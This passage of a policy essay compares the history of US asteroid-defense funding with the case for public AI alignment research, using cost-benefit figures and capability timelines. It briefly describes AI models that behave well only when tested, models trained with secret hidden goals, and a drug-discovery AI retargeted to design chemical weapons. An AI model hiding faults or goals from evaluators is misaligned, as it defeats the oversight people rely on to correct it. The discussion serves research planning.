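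The team then asked whether two telescopes would be worth buying: the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, at about $700 million to build and operate, and NASA's NEO Surveyor, at another $800 million. The answer depended mostly on the value the team put on a life. Rubin was worth its cost if a life was worth more than $1.18 million, and adding NEO Surveyor made sense above $3 million (Darden School of Business). Estimates of what governments actually pay to save a life range from $45,000 to $18.3 million, depending on the country and the situation, so a rich country would normally buy both.

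But by 2022 the expected cost of NEO Surveyor had roughly doubled, to about $1.6 billion. If saving lives were the telescope's only benefit, the threshold would also double, to about $6 million. The true threshold is higher because the model also counts avoided damage to property and the environment, and those benefits have not grown with the cost. It would still be under $14.2 million unless those other benefits made up nearly three-quarters of the telescope's original value. NEO Surveyor probably still passes the test, but by a much smaller margin.

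However, it passes only if foreign lives count. The thresholds seem to include victims in every country. If the United States counted only its own 4.3 percent of the victims, the threshold for NEO Surveyor would be about $140 million per life now, up from about $70 million at the original price.

The large area of the United States does not increase its share of the expected deaths from small asteroids. Wiener and Hamilton (2025) write in *Interplanetary Risk Regulation* that physically larger countries are more likely to be hit and may therefore have a stronger incentive to act. A country twice as large is twice as likely to be hit, but if it has the same number of people, they are spread half as thickly and a typical strike kills half as many. Canada is nearly 70 times the size of Bangladesh but has about a quarter of the people, so it should expect fewer deaths from small asteroids.

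An earlier estimate by the asteroid scientist Alan Harris, which Open Philanthropy quotes, is also discouraging. In 2012 Harris calculated that asteroids still posed a risk equivalent to 64 deaths a year worldwide, down from 250 before the modern surveys. Another 16 years of searching would cost about $1 billion and reduce this to 33. That is about $2 million for each death avoided, or $47 million for each American death avoided. Harris thought that "the hazard stuff might sell the program" but that the real value of the surveys was scientific.

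Harris's method seems to count benefits only for as many years as the work takes, but a catalog of orbits should stay useful for much longer. If it prevented 31 deaths a year for a century, the cost would fall to about $320,000 per death worldwide and $7.5 million per American death, which is below the official American figures. This assumes that someone deflects every dangerous asteroid astronomers find, or evacuates everyone in its way. With Newberry's 1 in 20 chance of success, the cost per American death would be 20 times higher. For small asteroids found decades ahead, Harris's assumption is probably closer to the truth, especially now that DART has worked.

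The table compares these estimates. The figures in the last column are those in the previous column divided by 0.043, so they are only a rough guide for the two telescopes.

| Work | Cost | Per life, worldwide | Per life, Americans only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large asteroids, using Newberry's total | $600 million | $31,600 | $730,000 |
| Large asteroids, spending to 2013 | $70 million | $3,700 | $86,000 |
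| The remaining large asteroids | $1.2 billion | $1.5 million | $35 million |
| Further surveys, by Harris's method | $1 billion | $2 million | $47 million |
| Rubin Observatory | $700 million | $1.18 million | $27 million |
| NEO Surveyor, original price | $800 million | $3 million | $70 million |
| NEO Surveyor, 2022 price | $1.6 billion | At least $6 million | At least $140 million |

The Rubin Observatory's full price is a poor guide to why the United States pays for planetary defense, because the government did not fund the observatory to protect against asteroids. The National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy paid for it (Supercluster), and it won its final funding for scientific goals unrelated to near-Earth objects, according to *Comparing NEO Search Telescopes* (2015). Using it to look for asteroids as well adds very little to the cost, which makes it an excellent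 buy for planetary defense.

### Why the money came so late

If the United States paid for planetary defense because its own benefit exceeded the cost, spending should have risen when the benefit rose or the cost fell. Neither change came before the budget began to grow in 2010.

The benefit was greatest at the start, when astronomers had found almost none of the asteroids. The network of telescopes that NASA proposed in 1992 would have cost perhaps $400 million over ten years in today's money, or about $500,000 per American life saved by Newberry's formula. The government did not build the network, although it easily passed the test.

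The case for the United States paying alone looked just as strong in the following decade. At the start of the 2000s, a British government task force estimated the chance of an impact by an asteroid large enough to kill at least 1.5 billion people at 1 in 250,000 a year, according to Insurance Journal (2017). This is an average of 6,000 deaths a year, about 260 of them American. The judge and economist Richard Posner, in a book on catastrophes, valued a life at only $2 million. Even at that value, the expected American loss was more than $500 million a year.

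A search could have prevented only part of that loss. If warnings would avert 1 death in 20, and 60 percent of the large asteroids were already cataloged, as they were by late 2002, finding the rest would still have been worth about $10 million a year to the United States. NASA was spending half that or less.

Costs did not fall either. According to *An Early Warning System for Asteroid Impact* (2010), NASA estimated in its 2007 analysis for Congress that reaching the 140-meter goal by 2020 would take $800 million to $1 billion on top of about $500 million for a basic system. The extra money would have bought either a second telescope like Rubin or a space telescope. NASA turned down that purchase in 2007 but went ahead in 2019 with NEO Surveyor, which now costs not far from the same amount after inflation.

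Meanwhile, the remaining risk was shrinking. Harris's 2012 estimate of 64 deaths a year included about three Americans. At $14.2 million per life, eliminating the entire risk would be worth about $39 million a year to the United States. NASA's spending has risen as the risk has fallen, from about $4 million a year when the risk was much larger to about $300 million now. Comparing one year's spending with one year's benefit exaggerates the mismatch, because a telescope's benefits last for decades.

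There is little sign that the United States was waiting for another country to pay, although the theory allows for this and a defender of the view could argue it. In 2009 the United States was the only country with an active government program to detect and track dangerous objects, according to the National Research Council's *Near-Earth Object Surveys and Hazard Mitigation Strategies*, so it had no other country to wait for. When NASA resisted a larger search in 2002, it did not argue that other countries should go first.

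A more likely reason is that nobody in government was doing the calculation. Wiener and Hamilton describe what Wiener calls the tragedy of the uncommons, in which people fail to act on extremely rare disasters because they respond to dangers they have seen, and deaths in the billions tend to leave them numb. Their paper applies this to contamination between planets, but it fits asteroids just as well. An official who funded a survey in 2003 would have had to cut something else that year for a benefit that would almost certainly never be seen.

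National self-interest therefore better explains why the United States could act without a treaty than why it acted when it did. It also explains why smaller countries did not try. By the same calculation, a country with a tenth of America's population would have paid $7.3 million for each of its own citizens saved by the search for large asteroids, and few governments value a life that highly.

### The private telescope

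Private donors might have stepped in if governments were slow. In 2012 the B612 Foundation, a California nonprofit that the former astronaut Ed Lu helped found, announced that it would build an infrared space telescope called Sentinel. The foundation expected the mission to cost $450 million over 12 years, or about $37 million a year. Sentinel would have found 90 percent of the asteroids over 140 meters, the goal Congress had given NASA.

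Goldstein reported in *Preventing Armageddon*, for National Public Radio, that by 2015 the foundation needed about $500 million and had raised about $10 million. The amount needed roughly equaled worldwide ticket sales for the film *Armageddon*. The foundation gave up on Sentinel in 2017.

Goldstein asked the economist Alex Tabarrok why everyone couldn't just contribute a dollar. Tabarrok answered that people would free ride and spend the dollar on a chocolate bar instead. At $450 million, Sentinel would have cost about $1.40 per American. A government can collect that through taxes, but a charity has to persuade people one at a time. Tabarrok had given money to a separate campaign to crowdfund a planetary defense system, but he predicted in Marginal Revolution's *Planetary Defense is a Public Good* that it would fail because of free riding.

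Free riding may not be the whole explanation, since people give large sums to causes that do nothing for them, and one billionaire could have paid for Sentinel. Donors had other reasons to hesitate. Open Philanthropy pointed out that no private group had ever launched a spacecraft into deep space, and B612 would have needed a custom-built one. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory was also proposing NEOCam, the future NEO Surveyor, for the same job, and donors may have expected the government to pay for it, as it eventually did.

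### Who else has paid

Some Americans objected to paying to protect everyone. At a hearing in 2013, Dana Rohrabacher, who had sponsored the 2005 survey act, asked what the government had done to "bring countries together that could contribute those billions of dollars," and suggested including Russia (Goldstein). Reason's *Asteroids* quotes a similar complaint from the magazine *Foreign Policy*, that a dangerous asteroid found by NASA would probably hit somewhere else. It probably would, since the United States covers only about 2 percent of the Earth's surface.

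The objection is fair, but it gave American negotiators little to bargain with. A country that gains more from a program than the program costs will pay even if nobody helps, and the other governments know it. Refusing to continue without them would have left Americans unprotected too. Two years after Rohrabacher's question, Goldstein found little international funding, although a United Nations committee was discussing asteroids. By then, the United States had doubled its own asteroid budget.

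Britain made the opposite choice and had no active government search by 2009. Its task force had studied the hazard when NASA was spending only a few million dollars a year, so a modest British program could have made a real difference. Britain is a rich country with less than 1 percent of the world's people, and it could reasonably expect the Americans to keep searching.

Other countries have since begun to pay for spacecraft. Europe's Hera, which launched in 2024 and reached DART's target in November 2026, carries an infrared camera from Japan. Europe is also preparing Ramses, again with Japanese help, to accompany the asteroid Apophis as it passes Earth in 2029. Both missions add to American work instead of repeating it, as we would expect from governments that don't want to pay twice for the same protection.

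China is preparing its own deflection test, which it hopes to carry out by 2030. This is harder to reconcile with the theory, because if one country's success protects everyone, a second country gains little by developing the same ability.

One possible reason is prestige, which Wiener and Hamilton think may also have partly motivated DART. Another is that a single mission might fail. A 2006 NASA study, quoted by Open Philanthropy, found that deflection campaigns may need to be 100 to 1,000 times more reliable than ordinary space missions. If each mission has a 1 in 5 chance of failing, and the failures are unrelated, two missions would both fail only 1 time in 25. A second country's spacecraft would therefore benefit the first country too.

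China may also want control over how an asteroid is deflected. Gradually pushing an asteroid off course moves its impact point across the Earth's surface, so Wiener and Hamilton warn that a deflection could raise the risk for some countries before it removes the risk for all. If the push stopped halfway, the asteroid would hit people who had been safe. The same technology could steer a harmless asteroid toward the Earth. A government that leaves deflection to another country saves money, but it may have no say in which way the asteroid moves.

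## The case that alignment research can follow the same path

Several writers have compared the danger from advanced AI with that from asteroids, but nobody seems to have argued in full that NASA's asteroid budget is a precedent for funding alignment research. Their work does contain most of the argument, which has three steps: a government has already paid for this kind of protection, ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify paying for it again, and supporters of alignment research could copy parts of NASA's program.

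### Who has compared asteroids with AI

Most of the comparisons are about urgency. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell answered colleagues who thought the danger was too far off to matter. He argued that if astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because we can't tell in advance how long a solution will take.

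In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2023) imagines that half of all astronomers give an approaching asteroid at least a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction. He would expect a rush to deflect it. He writes that half of the AI researchers in a 2022 survey gave AI at least that chance of causing human extinction, and that the main responses have been denial, mockery and resignation.

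Both writers imagine an asteroid already headed for Earth. The closest real case is 2024 YR4, which was far too small to threaten civilization and hardly changed NASA's budget. Tegmark's expectation therefore remains untested. NASA's spending may be a more useful precedent, because the agency paid to look for dangerous asteroids when it knew of none that would hit Earth.

Toby Ord writes in *The Precipice* that no other existential risk (a risk to humanity's whole long-term future) is handled as well as asteroids and comets. He puts the existential risk from AI over the next century at 1 in 10, about 12,000 times the remaining chance that a large asteroid hits the Earth. The philosopher William MacAskill (2022), in *What NASA's Spaceguard can teach us about our uncertain future*, recalls that few people took asteroids seriously even after scientists had proposed that one killed the dinosaurs.

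The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, draws a similar lesson in *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Other Global Risks*, a summary of a 2022 book chapter by Seth Baum and three colleagues. They compared AI with biotechnology, nuclear weapons, global warming and asteroids. Their most hopeful example was asteroids, because policymakers learned to take the risk seriously despite its high "giggle factor." But they also warn that a risk can be extremely severe without moving anyone to act, and NASA's budget before 2010 supports both points.

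The economist Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, comes closest to testing the funding precedent. She uses American spending on asteroids to predict how much governments might spend on AI risk, and reaches a discouraging answer.

### Paying to prevent something nobody has seen

The United States has paid for an asteroid search every year since 1998, under presidents of both parties, although no asteroid has destroyed a modern city. So elected politicians will sometimes pay for protection against disasters their voters have no memory of.

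Supporters of alignment research have no past catastrophe to point to, so they have to rely on theory, small failures in existing systems and expert opinion. The asteroid search began in a similar position, with a danger that most people knew from theory and films.

We can't infer from one success how often such efforts succeed, but planetary defense gives some idea of the scale of funding that Congress has accepted. It received roughly $340 million in its best-funded year, after nearly three decades of work. An alignment program of that size would have a precedent, but the economists who have studied AI risk want far more.

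### What cost-benefit analysis supports

Suppose the government could spend $1 billion on alignment research and lower by 1 in 100,000 the chance of a disaster that would kill a tenth of Americans. A tenth of 340 million people is 34 million, so the expected number of lives saved is:

34 million × 1/100,000 = 340

At $10 million per life, this is worth $3.4 billion, more than three times the cost. The spending would break even if it lowered the risk by only 1 in 340,000. The calculation excludes foreigners and people not yet born.

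The population figure is documented, and $10 million is close to what American agencies use. The 1 in 100,000 is made up, because nobody knows how much a billion dollars of alignment research would reduce the risk. Astronomers could predict a telescope's effect much better, because they could estimate how many asteroids there were and how many the telescope would find.

Shulman and Thornley make the most detailed argument of this kind in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* The paper is partly advice to longtermists, who are especially concerned with humanity's distant future. A government that gave enormous weight to future generations might demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. Shulman and Thornley argue that the interests of people alive today already justify spending much more.

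In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. From Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they calculate a 17 percent chance of one in the next century, or about 1.85 percent in the next decade. The average American therefore has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

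They then propose a package of measures against all three dangers, at a cost of less than $400 billion over the decade, and assume that it would lower the risk by at least a tenth of a percentage point. The rest is arithmetic:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so the package would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
2. At $7 million per life, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, these are worth $1.27 trillion.
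3. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years and loses 7 percent of its value for each year of waiting, it is worth $646 billion today.

About 80 percent of the benefit would go to Americans already alive, and that share alone would be enough for the package to pass a cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley think a risk reduction of half a percentage point is more realistic. With that figure and less cautious assumptions about the other numbers, the benefits come to more than 20 times the cost.

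Even the estimate of a tenth of a percentage point is a judgment, unsupported by any experiment or record of past events. They defend it by asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that match everything we know about ours, and to consider whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They call this "a low bar," and it may be.

The total is also a poor guide to the case for alignment research alone, because Shulman and Thornley allow only up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. That is about 3 percent of the costs they itemize, and nearly all the rest is for pandemics. By their cautious method, the AI spending would justify its cost if it lowered the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by about 1 in 65,000. If Ord's estimate of the danger from AI is right, that means removing about 1/700 of it. If the danger is a hundred times smaller,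 the spending would have to remove about a seventh of it, which is a lot to expect from a research program.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) reaches even larger sums. He starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease that threatened to kill about 0.3 percent of people. Many AI researchers think AI is at least as dangerous. In a survey of more than 2,500 of them, the median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question.

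In Jones's model, the ratio of spending on safety to all other spending should equal the effectiveness of the safety spending, times the risk, times the value of a life. His rough figures are:

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

The 0.01 means spending 1 percent more would cut the risk by 0.01 percent of its current level. The 180 means an average American's remaining life is worth about 180 years of ordinary consumption, which is equivalent to the usual figure of $10 million. Jones puts a question mark beside each of the first two numbers.

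In most of the scenarios he tried, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year was worthwhile even if he placed no value on future generations. The exceptions were scenarios in which the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. One percent of American GDP is about $290 billion, nearly a thousand times the planetary defense budget.

Chevalier doubts that any government would spend on that scale, and cites asteroid defense as evidence. She guesses that NASA's work since 2015 has halved the risk from asteroids, and generously estimates its cost at $3 billion. By her calculation, the government acted as if an American life were worth about $750,000, a tenth of the figure Jones's approach implies.

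Chevalier's estimate is probably far too low. She counts an asteroid big enough to destroy a city as killing everyone in the United States, wherever in the country it lands. She also starts from the full long-run risk, although by 2015 astronomers had found more than 90 percent of the large asteroids for very little money. If we count only the remaining tenth of the risk from large asteroids, the same method gives about $12 million per life, even if an impact would kill every American. The government has therefore paid at least the usual price for protection from asteroids, which makes it a more favorable precedent for alignment research than her figure suggests.

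Her point about scale is harder to answer. Nothing in the record of asteroid defense funding suggests that Congress would spend 1 percent of GDP to prevent an unfamiliar disaster, although this objection would not apply to a much smaller program.

A program can also pass a cost-benefit test and receive no funding, as the telescope network proposed in 1992 did. Shulman and Thornley hope that officials will accept their argument because American agencies already have to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations. But alignment research needs an appropriation, and Congress can appropriate money without that analysis. Shulman and Thornley concede that politicians have little incentive to push for this work and that few voters know about the risks, but they think determined advocates can change that.

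### A law that covers both dangers

Congress has already addressed asteroids and AI in the same law. Senator Rob Portman, a Republican, introduced the bill in June 2022 with one other Republican and two Democrats. The U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) includes pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, and accidental or deliberate harm from "emerging technologies" among its examples of global threats.

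The original bill would have set up a committee of senior officials from across the government, including NASA's administrator, to help the president assess these threats over the next 30 years. That October, Portman proposed adding the measure to the annual defense authorization bill (Congressional Record, 2022). The separate bill never got a vote in the full Senate (Congress Docket, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022*, 2022), but the measure became law in December as part of the defense bill. Under the final version, the secretary of homeland security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) coordinate the assessment (U.S. Code, *Assessment of global catastrophic risk*).

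The two agencies commissioned the work from a research center that RAND runs for the government. RAND (2024) assessed the risks from AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes, and described what risk managers should consider when planning for each.

The Act produced a study but did not create an alignment research program. Planetary defense was at roughly the same stage after 1990, when Congress ordered its first two asteroid studies. NASA began a sustained search in 1998, and the White House first requested a large funding increase in 2010. On the same timetable, counting from 2022, a sustained alignment program would begin in 2030 and the first large budget request would come in 2042.

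### What supporters could copy

Supporters of alignment research might shorten that timetable by copying the parts of NASA's program that worked. Five look promising, though not all of them brought in money. Planetary defense got its own budget line and carried out its public demonstration only after its funding had grown more than tenfold.

The 2005 act set a dated goal that gave NEO Surveyor its purpose, although the goal brought in no money at first. A similar goal for alignment research would need something to count, a target and a deadline. Congress might ask that by 2030 independent teams be able to find the hidden goal in nine out of ten AI models that other researchers have secretly trained to have one. Passing that test would show less about the danger from AI than a catalog of orbits shows about the danger from asteroids, so the choice of what to measure would matter a great deal.

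A separate budget line helped NASA pay for NEO Surveyor. Shulman and Thornley note that the National Science Foundation, which funds university research, has made $20 million in grants for AI safety. If Congress listed an amount for alignment research every year, proposals would compete with one another instead of with other computer science proposals, and supporters would notice a cut. Congress would be wise to list everyday research separately from any expensive computing facility, so that growth in one could not hide a decline in the other, as it has with NASA's spacecraft and surveys.

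NASA's inspector general helped planetary defense get a proper office, and the inspector general of whichever agency paid for alignment research could do the same for that field. Auditors could also check how much of the money went to alignment and how much went to ordinary AI research labeled as alignment. To judge the results, they would need a goal with a deadline, or something similar.

NASA's small early search found most of the large asteroids and gave the agency a working program that could use more money when the White House offered it in 2010. A small alignment program could likewise begin with grants, existing government computers and AI models that anyone can download. But the asteroid search stayed small for 12 years, and Jones assumes in his main scenario that the risk from AI arrives in 10. Supporters would want to start with a small budget but expand sooner, perhaps by agreeing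 beforehand which results would justify a larger one.

NASA's DART mission tested asteroid deflection in public, on a harmless target and with a minimum result set in advance. Alignment researchers could run a similar test on a model with a known fault, kept where it can do no damage. They would publish a prediction, try to remove the fault, and have an outside team check whether it was gone or the model had only learned to hide it. Such a test would probably impress officials and other researchers more than the public, since most Americans surveyed had not heard of DART.

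## The case that AI risk differs too much from asteroid risk

Asteroids move according to known laws, and a government does not change them by studying them. Companies build AI systems, sell them and replace them with more capable ones every few months. A critic could accept the whole history of NASA's asteroid budget and still doubt that alignment research would follow a similar path.

AI risk and asteroid risk differ in at least six important ways. Supporters of alignment funding have a reasonable reply to each, but some replies are much better than others. The difference in speed is the hardest to answer.

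### Counted asteroids and contested forecasts

Astronomers estimate the odds of an asteroid impact from old craters and from the objects they have counted. Nobody has a comparable record of AI disasters. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), the RAND study that followed from Congress's 2022 law on global catastrophes, compared the evidence on both dangers. The table gives some of its findings.

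| Danger | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Impact of an asteroid about 3 km across | Once in about 10 million years | Craters and observed objects |
| Nuclear war this century | Estimates from negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so |
| Engineered pandemic | No figure | Little evidence |
| AI catastrophe | "Deeply uncertain" | Little evidence and little rigorous modeling |

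In its technical sense, deep uncertainty means that analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, what drives the outcome, how likely each possibility is, or how to value the results. Asteroid estimates have been wrong too. NASA's 1998 estimate of the number of large asteroids was more than twice the current one. Astronomers corrected that error by looking at more of the sky, but AI researchers have nothing similar to count.

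Researchers have mostly estimated AI risk by surveying one another. Willis and colleagues cite a 2016 survey of 352 machine learning researchers in which the median chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, was 5 percent. The median was 2 percent in a similar survey of 296 people in 2019 and 5 percent again in one of 559 people in 2022. The larger survey that Jones cites had broadly similar results. The figures are fairly stable, but this shows only that opinion has not changed much. No one can check the answers against past cases, and a median doesn't show how far apart the individual answers are.

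Experts also disagree about what the evidence supports. Willis and colleagues found no compelling evidence that AI could take control from people within 30 years. The same year, *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (*Science*, 2024) warned of an "irreversible loss of human control" over AI systems. The RAND team searched the literature in September 2023, well before AI models could finish a day's skilled work by themselves, so its judgment may be out of date.

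The best reply is that governments often pay for protection even when there is no agreement on the odds. They spend heavily on preventing nuclear war, although estimates of its likelihood range from almost nothing to more than 80 percent. Willis and colleagues recommended a larger, coordinated program of federal research on global catastrophes despite the uncertainty, and partly to reduce it.

This reply justifies having a program better than it justifies any particular budget. In Jones's rough formula, the right amount to spend rises in proportion to the risk, so people whose risk estimates differ a hundredfold will also differ a hundredfold on how much to spend. Politicians also know from repeated experience that wars and pandemics happen.

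### A danger that companies create

Companies make AI, earn money from it and can lobby against limits on it, whereas asteroids have no maker for a government to regulate or charge. When a factory pollutes a river, a town would normally make the owner clean it up before asking taxpayers to fund research on water treatment. By the same logic, a government could require AI developers to show that their systems are safe and leave them to pay for the research.

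Willis and colleagues give this view some support. They found technical or logistical measures for every danger they studied except catastrophic risk from AI, for which they could offer only rules and further research. They also warn that developers may profit from a system without bearing the harm its errors cause. In an example they take from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, a prisoner may serve years too long because of an error in a commercial risk score, while the company that sold the score loses nothing.

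But regulation does not remove the need for research, because a regulator cannot require a safety test that nobody has invented. Companies also have little reason to pay for research that would also benefit their rivals. Suppose an alignment method would cost $10 million to develop and be worth $4 million to each of five developers. The total benefit would be $20 million, but any developer that paid for the method alone would lose $6 million. A government could pay for it and could then recover the money from all five.

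AI rules can also disappear quickly. A 2023 executive order required AI developers to share safety test results with the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

The difference between AI risk and asteroid risk still matters politically. No company lost money when NASA looked for asteroids. AI developers may welcome public research because it costs them nothing and lets politicians act without restricting what they do. Supporters of alignment funding therefore need to make sure that it does not replace regulation.

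### What companies already pay for

Private donors paid for very little of the asteroid search. The B612 Foundation never raised enough to build its telescope, so NASA's money usually funded work that would not otherwise have been done. Government money for alignment research may instead fund work that AI developers would do anyway. They already train their models to follow instructions, because customers would not pay for a model that didn't.

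If the government spent $100 million on alignment research and developers responded by cutting their own alignment budgets by $60 million, the field would gain only $40 million, and the other $60 million would in effect subsidize the developers. The $60 million figure is hypothetical, and the actual cut would depend on which projects the government chose.

Public money would achieve the most in research that companies have the least incentive to do or publish. One example is research on faults that do not hurt sales. A model might satisfy its customers for years even if it behaves well only when tested and differently when it has a chance to do serious damage. A second example is research that a company would rather keep secret because publishing it would help competitors.

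Governments could also pay for independent checks. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study suggesting that AI might have doubled the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, a leading AI developer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the published version was heavily redacted. A grant would solve that problem only if it came with a legal right to see the evidence and publish conclusions.

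The AI safety work that companies neglect, and that public money could fund, will also keep changing. As businesses give AI systems more freedom to act, a fault that does not affect sales today may become one that customers insist companies fix. A public program would then have to leave that work to the companies and look for problems they were still neglecting. NASA never had this difficulty, since no company was likely to take over the search for asteroids.

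### Protection only where developers use it

One successful asteroid deflection protects everyone, but an alignment method protects people only from the AI systems whose developers use it. Adoption therefore resembles a weakest-link good, where the protection everyone gets depends on whoever contributes least.

This reverses the effect of having more participants. Suppose ten countries each try to deflect an asteroid, and each attempt has only an even chance of working. If the failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one attempt works is:

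1 − 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 99.9%

Now suppose ten AI developers each have a 95 percent chance of applying an alignment method properly. The chance that all of them do is:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

Another country with a spacecraft makes everyone safer from asteroids, but another developer makes it less likely that every AI system is safe.

Supporters can reply that discovering a method is a different problem from getting everyone to use it. Discovery may still be a best-shot good, because one team can publish a method that every developer could apply. A government could usefully fund that research even if it had no power over developers abroad.

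Developers might also adopt a safety method without much pressure if it adds almost nothing to the cost of a model and does not make it less capable. If the method makes the model slower or weaker, each developer can gain an advantage by leaving it out. Research on reducing these drawbacks in existing methods could therefore be as valuable as research on new methods.

Causing a global disaster would probably take a very capable AI system, and only a few companies can build the most capable ones. Persuading those companies would provide most of the protection, at least until others caught up. But this work would have to continue, whereas deflecting an asteroid is finished once a spacecraft has pushed it off course.

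### Methods that also make AI more useful

Developers will adopt an alignment method most readily if it improves their products. A model that follows instructions more reliably is easier to sell, and the revenue can pay for a more powerful successor. Users may also trust it with more important work. Alignment research meant to reduce the danger could therefore bring it closer.

Making AI reliably do what its users intend could also help people who want to do harm. Willis and colleagues describe an experiment in which scientists changed the goal of a drug-discovery AI to reward toxicity. The system did what they wanted and produced designs for new chemical weapons. One of the scientists said that anyone who could code and had a computer and an internet connection could easily repeat the work, although making the chemicals would be much harder.

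Asteroid defense has a similar problem. The astronomers Sagan and Ostro (1994) argued in *Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions* that the technology for deflecting asteroids might be more dangerous than the asteroids. Anyone who could push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push a harmless one toward it. They thought this would be harder, but not vastly harder.

At the time, astronomers knew of about 100 Earth-crossing asteroids around 1 kilometer across. Only about one of these per century would pass close enough for someone to divert it into the Earth. Several nuclear explosions totaling about 60 megatons could put the best candidate, 1991 OA, on a collision course in 2070. But Sagan and Ostro expected a full survey to find about 2,000 such asteroids. With that many to choose from, a government or group that wanted to use one as a weapon might find a suitable candidate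 within a few years.

They did not think deterrence would be enough. Near the end of the Second World War, Hitler ordered the destruction of what the German people needed to survive, so a leader might use such a weapon even if it killed his own citizens.

They advised surveying the sky immediately but not developing deflection technology until someone found a threatening asteroid. A survey would probably give decades of warning, so waiting would do almost no harm. They admitted that this would not work for comets from the outer solar system, which might give only a few months' warning, but they thought a defense against those was beyond the world's means anyway.

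According to Nautilus' *Should We Really Be Messing with Asteroid Orbits*, Sagan put the chance of needing to deflect a natural asteroid in any 50-year period at about 1 in 10,000, and thought misuse of deflection technology was almost certainly more likely. His argument has since become stronger for large asteroids, because surveys have ruled out nearly all of the natural risk for the coming century while identifying many more asteroids that someone could try to use as weapons.

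Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* argues that asteroid weapons are not a serious danger, and the size of DART's effect supports that view. An asteroid 1 kilometer across and as dense as Dimorphos would have about 290 times its mass, so the same collision would change its speed by only about a hundredth of a millimeter per second. Sagan and Ostro worried mainly about nuclear explosives, which nobody has tested on an asteroid.

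NASA followed half of their advice. It found most of the large asteroids before testing deflection, but it launched DART without waiting to find a dangerous one. So the possibility of misuse did not stop the United States from paying for asteroid defense, and it need not rule out public funding for alignment research.

The problem is harder to avoid with AI. Turning an asteroid into a weapon would take a deliberate and very unusual crime, while alignment research could speed up AI through ordinary commercial sales. Sagan and Ostro could also recommend waiting because a large impact was unlikely for hundreds of thousands of years. Postponing alignment research would make sense only if the development of more powerful AI were postponed too.

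A government could reduce the problem by favoring research that reveals faults over research that makes models more obedient. The division would be imperfect, because a developer that learns about a fault can fix it and sell a better product. But a method that speeds up AI somewhat is still worth having if it reduces the danger more than the extra time would have.

### Twenty-two years and 3.6 months

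The NEO Surveyor telescope is planned to launch in September 2027, nearly 22 years after the 2005 act, and will then need at least another decade to finish the search.

The United States could move this slowly with little risk because the danger was not growing. The chance that an asteroid of 140 meters or more would hit the Earth during those 22 years was only about 1 in 900. Willis and colleagues expected the risk from asteroids to stay level or fall over the next decade. They expected the risk from AI to rise, although they had little confidence about how fast.

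AI systems are becoming more capable. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report for METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured progress by how long a task would take a skilled person. They found that the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models can now do tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours, when the answers are easy to check.

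If a new alignment program first appeared in the president's budget request for fiscal year 2028, it would get no money before October 2027. By then, at the current rate, the length of task AI can complete would have grown about sevenfold, to roughly 190 hours, or nearly five weeks of full-time work.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predict that AI will probably overtake human AI researchers during 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By "overtake" they mean that a company would rather have AI researchers alone than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. If they are right, the alignment program would still be hiring staff when its results were needed.

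How much weight these dates deserve depends on whether METR's measurements apply outside its tests. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the figures in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. The task lengths were less certain and could be 2.3 times too high or too low. At the current rate of doubling, an error of that size would shift the dates by only about four months.

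*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports a much larger gap. Naam checked benchmark estimates of how long a task AI can complete 80 percent of the time against data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. The estimates were 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would take 18 months at METR's rate. The delay could be longer, because Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure was growing more slowly than the forecasts. But even a ten-year delay would leave alignment researchers with less than half the time NEO Surveyor took.

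The best reply is that engineering took up a fairly small part of those 22 years. For 13 of them, NASA had a proposal for the telescope but had not agreed to build it. Once NASA was willing and had a plan, it moved much faster. DART launched about five years after engineers had a formal list of requirements, and in 1998 NASA announced a program office less than eight weeks after adopting its first survey goal. Alignment research does not require building a rocket, so an agency that already had money and legal authority could begin awarding grants within months.

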